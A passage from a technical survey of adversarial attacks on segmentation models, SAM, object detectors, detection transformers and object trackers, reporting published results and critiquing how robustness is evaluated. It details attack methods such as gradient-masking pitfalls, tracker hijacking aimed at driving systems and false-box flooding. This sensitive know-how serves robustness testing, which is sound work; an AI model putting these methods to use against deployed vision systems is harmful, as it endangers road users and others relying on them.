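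Their own attack, TsallisPGD, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$ and raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1. The early steps concentrate on pixels the model classifies correctly with high confidence, and by the end the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A single run leaves 30.7% in the same test, close to the 28.1% that SEA reaches with three runs.

Unlike AutoAttack, SEA has no black-box component, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients. Croce and colleagues leave adding one to future work and argue that masking is rarely a problem with adversarial training. However, DDC-AT may be an exception.

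### How DDC-AT came to look robust

Halmosi and Jelasity tested DDC-AT on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. Besides PGD, they used an attack that raises the cross-entropy loss at the output while turning the backbone's features towards a random direction, so it doesn't depend only on gradients from the final layer. The table gives mIoU, with the number of steps in brackets.

| Training | No attack | PGD (6) | PGD (120) | Features and output (120) |
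|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DDC-AT | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| PGD, half the images adversarial | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| PGD, all images adversarial | 42.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The two models trained on half-adversarial batches appear more robust under PGD than the model trained only on adversarial images. Under the combined attack, their performance collapses, while the fully adversarial model performs about as well as it did under PGD. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on half-adversarial batches masks the gradients that PGD relies on.

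In a larger follow-up study from the same group, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation: Trying Harder Pays Off*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks at 8/255 on 22 adversarially trained models and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four of the ten attacks came from an early version of SEA. Every model whose training images were half adversarial had a pixel accuracy of about 0.5% or less, including DDC-AT and the group's own retrained models based on SegPGD. The DDC-AT and SegPGD models tolerated slightly larger changes than ordinary models, up to about 0.5/255 instead of 0.25/255, but both limits are smaller than one brightness step.

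Training only on adversarial images preserved more accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, one model trained this way with SegPGD had 79.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.2% under attack. But background makes up 74% of the dataset's pixels, and on the objects themselves the model scored 38.5% on clean images and 9.1% under attack.

### Large objects survive, small ones vanish

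The robust-backbone models of Croce and colleagues did best in this study, but Halmosi and colleagues argue that these models protect large objects but not small ones. The usual mIoU pools each class's pixels over all images. If one photograph has a bird of 10,000 pixels and another has a bird of 100, a model that segments the first perfectly and misses the second scores 10,000/10,100, or 99%, for birds. Halmosi and colleagues also average the overlap computed separately for each image, which gives 50% in this example.

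| Smaller robust-backbone model, PASCAL VOC | No attack | All ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8% | 71.8% |
| mIoU, pooled by class | 72.1% | 32.8% |
| mIoU, averaged by image | 74.1% | 13.2% |

The SegPGD-based model that kept 46.2% accuracy scores 13.3% image-wise, almost the same as the robust-backbone model, but its pooled mIoU is only 5.9%. Halmosi and colleagues attribute the difference to the large objects that the robust-backbone model preserves, which dominate the pooled total. In their example images, the attacks erase small birds completely but leave much of a large one, which is consistent with this explanation.

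Their numbers suggest that something else also lowers the image-wise score. One of the ten attacks barely affected this model, leaving 92.4% pixel accuracy and a pooled mIoU of 69.1%, yet the image-wise score fell from 74.1% to 20.0%. Lost objects can hardly explain so large a drop. A few stray pixels could explain it if each class that the model wrongly predicts counts as zero overlap in the image's average. For example, an image with background and a bird, both at 90%, would fall to 30% if the model also predicted specks of four other classes. The 13.2% therefore probably exaggerates how many small objects disappear. Separate scores for different object sizes would settle the question more directly.

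### Attacking a model without access to it

Adversarial examples made on one segmentation model often have little effect on another, especially a defended one. Croce and colleagues tested this on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, where their robust model had 69.1% clean accuracy. At 8/255, examples made on an undefended model with the same architecture reduced accuracy to 68.6%, and examples made on a less robust defended model reduced it to 63.1%. A direct attack with SEA reduced it to 33.3%. As with the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, a transfer test from an undefended source provides almost no evidence about the robustness of a defended target.

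*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations for why attacks transfer poorly between segmentation models. The first is that a model can use context to recover an object that an attack has disturbed, such as a motorcycle whose rider it also recognises. The second is that an attack is fitted to the image regions its source model relies on, and other models rely on different ones. To weaken both effects, SegTrans divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random patch in each and blacks out the rest. At every step it adds up the gradients from five such copies, so that the attack can't depend on the whole scene.

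Song and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the number of mIoU points lost. They made adversarial examples on FCN, an older architecture, and used them to attack a DeepLabV3+ model with a clean mIoU of 75.6% on PASCAL VOC. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD lowered the model's mIoU by 37.9 points, EBAD (an attack that combines several source models) by 49.9, and SegTrans by 62.6.

Some of this advantage comes from SegTrans changing the image more. All the attacks had the same limit per pixel, but their published signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical change of about 7.5 brightness steps for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD. MI-FGSM, a classifier attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps, is a fairer comparison because its typical change was about 6.2 steps. It lowered the model's score by 51.1 points, so SegTrans is still stronger, but by a smaller margin.

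Song and colleagues also conclude that the choice of source model has little effect, but their results contradict this. Adversarial examples reduced a PSPNet's mIoU from a clean score of 71.5% by between 31.3 and 69.9 points, depending on the source model. The most effective source was an FCN with the same type of backbone, ResNet-50, whose examples did slightly more damage than those made on the PSPNet itself (66.4 points). An attacker who guesses the backbone correctly may need to know little else about the model.

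### Segment Anything and other promptable models

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines any object the user marks with a point or a box, without relying on a fixed list of classes. SAM 2 extends this to video by keeping a memory of earlier frames, and SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase and outlines everything that matches it. The attacker usually doesn't know which prompt the user will give, so a change to the image designed for one point may fail when the user clicks elsewhere.

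*Robust SAM* (2025) attacks SAM by disrupting features that point and box prompts share, and its attack also works on SAM 2. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) introduces a universal perturbation for SAM 2, a fixed pattern meant to work on any video and any prompt. The attacker uses the public model and public videos, but needs no access to the video under attack.

Another weak point of SAM 3 is its shared decision about whether the requested concept is present in the image. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) targets this decision. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) also attack it in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, training one pattern on 100 videos with a budget of 10/255. For each object, they gather several wordings, points and boxes, and pick the prompts that draw the strongest response from the model. They then adjust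 the pattern so that the model's confidence that the object exists falls towards 1% for all three types of prompt. A further loss makes the model's memory change between frames differently than it would on the clean video.

This pattern cut SAM 3's average mIoU on video from 77.7% to 18.3%, on datasets that were mostly not used in its training. Zhou and colleagues adapted DarkSAM, an older attack designed for the first SAM, to the same task, and it reduced mIoU to 73.7%. The attack from *Vanish into Thin Air* reduced it to 29.8%.

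With text prompts, mIoU fell from 68.5% to 0.0% on the one dataset that has them. Averaged over three other video datasets, mIoU fell from 74.7% to 7.5% with point prompts and from 83.9% to 35.3% with boxes. A box already gives the model the object's location and size, which probably leaves less for the attack to hide. On single images, even boxes gave little protection, and the overall average fell to 2.5%. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAM 2's memory weakens attacks. SAM 3 inherits that memory, which may be why the attack does less damage on video.

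The defences tested were corrupting the images and removing some of the network's weights. Under the strongest corruption, mIoU fell from about 70% to 40% on clean videos and stayed below 15% on attacked ones. An adversarially trained SAM 3 was not tested.

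## Testing image object detectors

A segmentation model predicts one label per pixel, but most object detectors score thousands of candidate boxes and discard nearly all of them. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes near-duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeating this with the remaining boxes. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first select promising regions, then classify each one and refine its box. One-stage detectors such as SSD, YOLO and FCOS predict boxes and classes in a single pass.

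Duplicate boxes make an object harder to hide. Suppose ten candidate boxes cover the same pedestrian, with confidences from 0.6 to 0.95, and the detector reports anything above 0.5. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps the 0.95 box and deletes the other nine. If an attack lowers only that box to 0.3, the next most confident box takes its place, so the attacker has to push all ten below 0.5 to hide the pedestrian. The attacker needs to raise only one background box above 0.5 to make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there.

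### Which loss to attack

A detector's training loss adds up two kinds of error. Suppose an image has $K$ labelled objects. Object $i$ has the class $y_i$ and the box $b_i$, and the detector predicts the class $p_i$ and the box $q_i$. The loss is then

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, C(p_i, y_i) + R(q_i, b_i) \,\big]$$

where $C$ penalises a wrong class and $R$ a misplaced box. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, include a third term for whether a box contains any object at all.

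An attacker can run PGD on a detector's whole loss or on one part of it, or can change the answers that the loss treats as correct. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) lists three common goals: vanishing (hiding objects), fabrication (inventing them) and mislabelling. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025) presents an attack called AFOG, which has versions for the first two. The vanishing version treats "no objects" as the correct answer and changes the image to move the detector's output towards it. The fabrication version treats even low-confidence candidates as real objects.

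*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) compares three attack objectives on PASCAL VOC, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The first attack raises only the class loss, the second only the box loss, and the third both. The third uses weights that depend on how many objects of each class are in the image, so that a row of parked cars doesn't outweigh a single cyclist. The scores are AP50, which counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 50%. MTD, CWAT and AARD are published defences.

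| Detector and training | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| SSD, ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD, plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
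| SSD, AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Attacking the class loss, the box loss or both works against an undefended detector. The choice matters once a detector has had adversarial training. Attacking the class loss alone then lowers the detector's score about as much as attacking both losses, or slightly more, while attacking the box loss alone leaves the score about twice as high.

Part of this gap arises because AP50 counts badly placed boxes as correct. A box 100 pixels wide can shift 33 pixels sideways and still pass the 50% overlap test, but only 14 pixels under a 75% rule. Li and colleagues also published scores under the stricter rule for attacks at 4/255 on COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object. For an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the box attack reduced AP50 from 49.3 to 40.5, and the class attack reduced it to 25.5. Under the 75% rule, the two attacks were almost equally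 harmful, reducing the score from 31.6 to 17.0 and 15.1 respectively. For FCOS, the class attack remained much more harmful under the 75% rule, reducing the score from 32.4 to 15.9, compared with 28.0 for the box attack. A tester who needs exact positions, for instance to judge the distance to a car, should run both attacks and report the stricter score too.

Most of the errors under the class attack were missed objects and background mistaken for objects. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size follows clean accuracy at that size. In their results, however, the Faster R-CNN kept 55% of its clean score on large objects and 37% on small ones, so its score also fell by a larger proportion on small objects.

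### How a smaller step size broke a defence

MTD (2019) and CWAT (2021) are forms of adversarial training with different attack objectives. MTD uses the larger of the two losses for each object, and CWAT uses their weighted sum. AARD (2022) combines adversarial and ordinary training and adds a discriminator, which classifies images as attacked or clean. Its designers reported an AP50 of 41.5 under the class-loss attack, about twice that of the other methods in the table.

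Li and colleagues repeated that test with the released code and model and the same budget. They changed only the step size of PGD, from the full budget (8 on the 0–255 scale) to a quarter of it (2). AARD's score fell to 0.7, lower than that of an undefended SSD.

PGD searches coarsely when its step is 8, the full budget. If it starts from the clean image, it can change each colour value only by −8, 0 or 8, because each step moves the value by 8 and the total change cannot exceed 8. A step of 2 allows nine possible changes and alters the image more gradually. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator worked only against large perturbations and that several small updates easily got past it. The earlier tests had used only FGSM and PGD with full-budget steps, so they had not tried small updates.

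AARD's clean accuracy was already a reason for suspicion, because it lost only 0.8 points on clean images while the three adversarially trained SSDs in the study lost 21 to 22. A tester could then have varied the step size, which takes only a few extra runs. Li and colleagues tried steps of a tenth, a quarter, a half and the whole of the budget, and found a quarter the most damaging. Reducing the budget is another useful check. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so if a detector scores lower at 2/255, the attack at 8/255 has failed to find a more damaging change that it was allowed to make.

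MTD and CWAT resisted the finer attack, but neither clearly beat adversarial training on the ordinary loss. On Faster R-CNN, the three methods scored within a point of each other under the class attack. All three improved considerably when Li and colleagues started from an adversarially trained backbone.

Their own evaluation is also limited to three attacks, none of them black-box. They left out AutoAttack because it is slow on detectors and some of its parts only work on classifiers. The scores of about 20 for defended detectors are therefore upper bounds that a stronger attack might lower. Lébé and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not protect a detector against attacks it didn't train on. They test with six attacks, including separate ones for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling.

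### A benchmark of 137 models

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors with the same approach. Its 6,139 evaluations include attacks of up to 20 steps and ordinary image corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. It defines a model's reliability as the model's worst score under any of the attacks.

At 8/255 almost every segmentation model failed completely, so there were no differences to analyse. Attacks with an L2 limit were milder, and the models with better clean scores also did better under them. For detectors this link was weak at best, and the paper describes it as weakly positive in one place and absent in another. A few detectors, such as DDQ-DETR and GLIP, did well both on clean images and under attack, but only with large backbones.

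The type of backbone made little difference to detectors' adversarial robustness. Transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were slightly more robust than convolutional ones, which combine neighbouring pixels. Their advantage was much clearer under blur and noise. Size helped moderately, but less than expected from image classification. Among segmentation models, Mask2Former resisted attacks better than InternImage despite having far fewer parameters.

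The benchmark tests detectors only with FGSM, PGD and BIM, an earlier relative of PGD, because these attacks run unchanged on every architecture. The paper argues that such generic attacks are good enough for comparing models. This holds only if the models would rank the same under a better attack, and newer results on transformer detectors show that they may not.

### Detection transformers

DETR, introduced in 2020, does not use NMS. An encoder updates the backbone's features at each image location with a weighted average of the features at all locations. These weights are called attention. A decoder then uses a fixed set of queries, each of which returns one object or nothing, and training matches each real object to exactly one query. Attacks designed around dense candidate boxes therefore have far fewer boxes to exploit in DETR. Later variants such as DINO use deformable attention, in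 which each location draws on only a few sampled points.

Switching to transformers didn't make detectors robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) used a plain PGD attack on the class loss, with perturbations limited to 10/255. The attack reduced a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.0 to 7.0 AP on COCO, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. AFOG is more effective with a smaller limit of 8/255 and ten steps. It attacks the class and box outputs together and learns a map that strengthens the perturbation in some parts of the image and weakens it in others.

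Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attack the encoder's attention rather than the detector's output. They find the image locations inside confidently detected boxes, choose a corrupted attention pattern for those locations, and use PGD to move the real pattern towards it. In the simplest version, called dispersion, the corrupted pattern gives every location equal weight. Suppose the attention scores from an object's location to three places are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Dispersion makes the scores equal, so each weight becomes one third and the object's features blend with everything else in the image.

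Attacking the weights instead of the scores was far less effective, leaving DETR at 7.96 rather than 0.97. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute this to gradients shrinking as they pass back through the softmax. This is a mild version of the problem that made defensive distillation look robust, but here it occurs in an undefended model.

The table gives COCO mAP for six of the eight detectors they tested, with the same budget and number of steps for both attacks.

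| Detector and backbone | No attack | AFOG | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA (over a billion parameters) | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

The ConvNeXt model has the lowest score of all eight under AFOG, but under dispersion it scores about four times as high as either DETR. The most effective corruption also depends on the detector. Reversing the order of the attention scores reduces the Swin-L model's score to 1.44. Random noise of the same size leaves it at 56.2, so the damage comes from the direction of the change, not its size.

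### Transfer between detectors and between tasks

Detectors and segmentation models often start from the same backbones, so one adversarial example might fool both. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 1,000 street scenes. They attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation models (which outline each object separately) and ran every model on every set of adversarial images. They used 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, twice the usual budget. The table shows the remaining mAP of three of the models, with clean mAP in brackets.

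| Examples made on | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (30.2) | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 (19.8) | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T (31.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 0.01 | 20.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 24.7 | 13.4 | 22.4 |

Adversarial examples transfer between detection and segmentation. Those made on the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN cut Mask R-CNN's score by 92%, and those made on Mask R-CNN cut the detector's score by 71%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the rest of the model. The first column supports this: examples made on RetinaNet, a different detector with the same backbone, worked almost as well as those made on the target itself, while examples made on a Faster R-CNN with another backbone worked poorly.

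The last column doesn't fit this pattern. Mask2Former shares the target's Swin-T backbone but was the worst source, and the best was RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. One possible reason is that PGD worked less well on Mask2Former itself, and an attack that is weak on its source model probably transfers less well. Mask2Former kept 2.8 mAP when attacked directly, while the other segmentation models and RetinaNet kept at most 0.04.

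Chen and colleagues use the imperfect transfer of attacks between models as a defence. They run a detector and a segmentation model on the same image and raise an alarm if the two disagree about which objects are present. With the best pairs of models, an attacked image got a lower agreement score than a clean one 99.9% of the time. But each attack in their main test targeted only one model. An adaptive attacker would optimise against both at once and try to make their errors match.

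Adversarial training changes how attacks transfer between detectors. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone, but the effect could be small. Their adversarially trained DN-DETR, a descendant of DETR, had an AP50 of 49.1 on clean images and 27.7 under direct attack. It scored about 34 on examples made against other detectors with the same backbone and 35 to 36 on examples made against detectors with a different one. Those detectors were also adversarially trained, and the examples made against them caused over 60% of the drop in AP50 that a direct attack caused.

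Adversarial examples transfer almost without loss within the DETR family. Nazeri and colleagues measure transfer as the target model's AP loss divided by the source model's. For PGD on COCO, this ratio was 94% to 109% between DETR variants but only a little over half from DETR to Faster R-CNN, even though all these models use ResNet backbones. They also say that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN, with ratios of 67% to 71%, but these ratios are misleading because FGSM does so little damage to the source model. For examples made on the ResNet-50 DETR, Faster R-CNN's loss works out at about 8 AP points under FGSM and 18 under PGD.

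Attacks in the other direction, from convolutional detectors to transformers, are even weaker. Yahn and colleagues describe three attacks, UEA, RAD and GHFD, that generate adversarial examples on Faster R-CNN. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, these reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to between 12.7 and 28.5, and that of the Swin-L version of DINO from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7. Pham and colleagues report black-box success rates of up to 98%, but their attack keeps adding noise until it reaches a chosen distortion or success rate, so the figure isn't comparable with results at a fixed budget.

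Adversarial examples made on classifiers can also fool detectors. The GALD attack creates examples using transformer classifiers and applies them to detectors with a similar architecture. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it halved DETR's score to 20.6. This was a larger drop than two of the three attacks made on Faster R-CNN caused, though AFOG does far more damage at half the budget with direct access to the detector. There is also some evidence of transfer from detectors to classifiers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches designed against convolutional person detectors also fool transformer classifiers, but it does not compare them with ordinary patches, so it is unclear how much of the effect is adversarial.

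## Testing trackers

A detector treats every image separately, but a tracker carries information from one frame to the next. A single-object tracker keeps a small image of its target from the first frame, called the template. It compares this with a search region around the target's last position and moves the box to the best match. A multi-object tracker links a detector's boxes into tracks. It predicts where each object will be next, commonly with a Kalman filter (a running estimate of position and velocity that each new measurement corrects), and matches new boxes to the predictions they overlap. Fixed rules determine when it creates and deletes tracks.

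A tracker's memory of earlier frames helps both the tracker and an attacker. If a detector misses a pedestrian for a few frames, the tracker's prediction fills the gap. But a wrong position in one frame becomes the starting point for the next, and a template corrupted once spoils every later comparison. Consecutive frames also look alike, so the perturbation for one is a good first guess for the next, which saves the attacker work.

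### Sixty misses in a row

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) gives recommended tracker settings for video at 30 frames per second. The tracker creates a track after the detector finds an object in 6 consecutive frames, and deletes the track after 60 frames without a match. An attacker who only hides a car from the detector must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames to delete its track. If the attack succeeds independently in each frame with probability $p$, the probability of 60 consecutive successes is $p^{60}$.

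| Success per frame | Track deleted after 60 misses | Track deleted after 5 misses | False track created after 6 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 59% | 53% |
| 98% | 30% | 90% | 89% |

Jia and colleagues put the success rate an attack needs at 98.3%, which is 59/60. If frames are independent, that rate gives only a 36% chance of 60 misses in a row. But real failures tend to cluster, since a patch may work at some distances and angles and fail at others, and this makes long runs of misses more likely than the formula suggests. Adding a false object is much easier than deleting a real one, because the false detection has to last only six frames.

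### Moving a track instead of deleting it

Jia and colleagues designed an attack, tracker hijacking, that gets around the 60-frame rule by giving the car's track a false velocity. In the first attacked frame, a patch on the car makes the detector lose the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The attacker chooses the largest shift at which the tracker will still match the false box to the car's track. In any further attacked frames, the attacker only needs to erase the real box.

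Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the image. The tracker accepts a match if the overlap between the boxes (intersection over union) is at least 30%, and its filter moves the track halfway towards each new measurement. A false box 50 pixels to the left has an overlap of 50/150, or 33%, so the tracker accepts it. The track moves 25 pixels and acquires a velocity of 25 pixels per frame. In the second frame the attacker erases the real box, and the track coasts to 50 pixels from the car. The attack is over by the third frame, but the predicted box is 75 pixels from the car. The overlap is 25/175, or 14%, so the tracker rejects the real box. If the attack had stopped after one frame, the overlap in the second frame would have been 33% and the track would have recovered.

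The old track can now drift for two seconds before the tracker deletes it, while the real car has no track for the 0.2 seconds it takes to create one. Jia and colleagues warn that a parked car's track could drift into the road and cause an emergency stop, or that the track of a car ahead could drift out of the lane while the car itself briefly has no track.

The attack was tested with the YOLOv3 detector on 20 driving clips, picked by hand from 100 random ones. It needed two to three frames on average. Three frames gave a success rate of nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only erased the car. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new measurements. These figures count only frames in which the patch fooled the detector as planned, so they don't measure how hard it is to fool the detector. The patches were also digital,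 and the attacker knew the tracker's settings.

### Flooding a tracker with false boxes

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) took the simpler approach of attacking only the detector. They altered images digitally in the driving simulator CARLA, although the paper's subtitle refers to image sensors. Their loss rewarded small, confident boxes, so the detector reported many objects that weren't there. They took one gradient step per frame, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and carried the perturbation forward over 300 frames.

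The main score, HOTA, is the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy (how well the tracker keeps the same identity on the same object). With YOLOv3 as the detector, the attack reduced HOTA from 53–56% to 15–17% across four trackers (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT). With YOLOv4, HOTA fell to 25–27%. HOTA under attack varied by about two points between trackers and about ten between detectors, so the trackers' linking stage itself offered little protection.

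Another score, MOTA, is one minus the ratio of all errors to true objects. It fell as low as −773%, or 8.7 errors for every real object, and nearly all of these errors were false boxes. The damage to a driving system could be smaller. When Wu and colleagues trained one universal pattern for all frames, most of the false objects were birds with YOLOv3 and chairs with YOLOv4. A system that tracks only vehicles would discard both.

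Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *F&F Attack*, combine the two approaches by erasing true boxes and placing false ones around them. They argue that fooling the detector alone takes many successive frames, and that an attack on one linking method may not work on another.

### Trackers that pass queries forward

Newer multi-object trackers extend the DETR detectors from the previous section. They reuse the query that detected a person in one frame to find the same person in the next, so detection and linking become one step, with no Kalman filter to attack. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks on this design. The flooding attack turns unused queries into confident false tracks that resemble real ones and compete with them for a fixed number of places. The memory attack makes each track's internal state as unlike its previous state as possible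 and shrinks it towards zero.

The table gives HOTA on MOT20, a set of crowd videos with about 150 people per frame. Each perturbation covered a single frame, with a budget of 8/255. Daedalus is an older attack that makes detectors output many false boxes.

| Tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Hijacking | Flooding | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 58.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
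| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 33.4 | 49.3 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 54.9 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for older trackers don't work on these trackers. That is true of hijacking on MOTRv2, but Daedalus does as much damage as the new flooding attack on the first three trackers. The new attacks have a clear advantage only on MeMOTR and Samba, which keep an explicit long-term memory. No attack does the most damage in every case, so a tester needs several attacks here too.

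An attack can disrupt how a tracker assigns identities without reducing its detection accuracy. On MOT17, a set of less crowded videos, the memory attack lowered MOTR's association accuracy from 70.4 to 42.2, while detection accuracy rose slightly, from 49.9 to 51.4. In one example, MeMOTR lost every track after a single attacked frame and began new ones only about 15 clean frames later.

Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated two attacks on the camera itself: sound at a frequency that shakes its stabiliser and blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. They optimised the blur and stripes within ranges that earlier hardware experiments had produced, and applied them for three frames. On MOT20, blur reduced MOTR's HOTA from 55.1 to 36.2, while the other four trackers lost 5 to 8 points under either attack. These losses are relative to clean video, so unoptimised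 blur or stripes might have caused some of the same loss. Optimisation took about three seconds per frame, which is about 90 times too slow to tailor the interference to live video at 30 frames per second.

### Four ways to attack a single-object tracker

Per-frame attacks run PGD or a similar method on every search region. RTAA, for example, reverses the labels of the tracker's candidate boxes, shifts and rescales their target coordinates, and follows the gradient towards them. Template attacks alter only the stored picture of the target, so the attacker acts once. Universal attacks compute one pattern in advance for many videos. Query-based attacks need no gradients. The IoU attack, for instance, adds noise to a frame, checks where the tracker puts its box, and keeps adjusting the noise to reduce the overlap with the earlier box.

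Some attackers instead train a network that produces a perturbation in one pass. CSA, the cooling-shrinking attack, uses such networks to lower the tracker's response at the target and shrink its predicted box.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran several of these attacks on the drone tracker AVTrack in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The success score is the share of frames in which the predicted box meets a threshold for overlap with the true box, averaged over a range of thresholds.

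| Attack on AVTrack | Success score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0 |
| Random noise | 61.8 |
| CSA (trained generator) | 47.6 |
| TTAttack (universal) | 35.9 |
| UAP (universal) | 35.8 |
| RTAA (per frame) | 12.4 |

RTAA's advantage comes with a drop in the tracker's speed from 79.5 frames per second without an attack to 4.6, which is too slow for live video.

### Robust trackers, or unsuitable attacks?

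Most of these attacks date from the time of Siamese trackers, which pass the template and the search region through the same network and score a list of candidate boxes. In *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024) tested four of them on seven trackers, using the VOT2022, UAV123 and GOT-10k datasets. Two attacks were white-box (SPARK and RTAA) and two were black-box (CSA and the IoU attack). The table gives the average overlap with the true box on GOT-10k, in percent. A dash means the attack could not be applied.

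| Tracker | No attack | CSA | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack (transformer) | 72.9 | 71.6 | 59.7 | – | – |
| TransT (transformer) | 72.3 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| MixFormer (transformer) | 69.6 | 63.8 | 62.5 | – | – |
| PrDiMP | 64.5 | – | 58.5 | – | – |
| DiMP | 60.2 | – | 54.9 | – | – |
| SiamRPN (Siamese) | 40.6 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 3.2 |
| DaSiamRPN (Siamese) | 38.9 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 3.7 |

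SPARK and RTAA need a class label and box coordinates for each candidate. TransT still produces them, but MixFormer and ROMTrack predict a final box directly, so neither attack can be applied to them. CSA is a transfer attack here because its generators were trained against another Siamese tracker, SiamRPN++.

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues conclude that the newer transformers are more robust and that existing attacks didn't challenge them much. The evidence better supports the second conclusion. TransT lost 6% and 26% of its overlap under the two black-box attacks, but 81% and 93% under the white-box attacks. It would have looked fairly robust if tested only on the black-box attacks. MixFormer and ROMTrack never faced a white-box attack, so their small losses can't be compared with TransT's white-box losses.

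The lack of a candidate list also does little to protect a tracker, because an attacker can differentiate the tracker's training loss instead. RTAA reduced the success score of AVTrack, another transformer tracker, by 81%. An attack based on training loss almost completely disabled the event-camera tracker described below, which also has a transformer backbone. These results make it likely, but do not prove, that MixFormer and ROMTrack would fail in the same way.

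The query-based results deserve similar caution. The IoU attack starts from random noise, and with an unlucky start it sometimes failed to finish one video in 48 hours. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues stopped its final loop after 10 steps when they tested it on ROMTrack, and the success score fell by only 4% to 9%. More steps might have produced a larger drop.

The perturbation limits in the white-box tests may be looser than they appear. On UAV123, raising SPARK's limit from 2.55 to 40.8 brightness steps made almost no difference to TransT. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggest that perturbations carried over from earlier frames make the attack less sensitive to the limit. Another possible explanation is that their pseudocode applies the limit to what each iteration adds rather than to the total change. Ten iterations at a limit of 2.55 could then add up to about 25 steps, plus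 any change carried over from earlier frames. Even at the smallest limit, seven frames of one video scored below 50% on a standard measure of similarity to the original, which a change of 2.55 steps is very unlikely to cause.

### Trackers that skip layers

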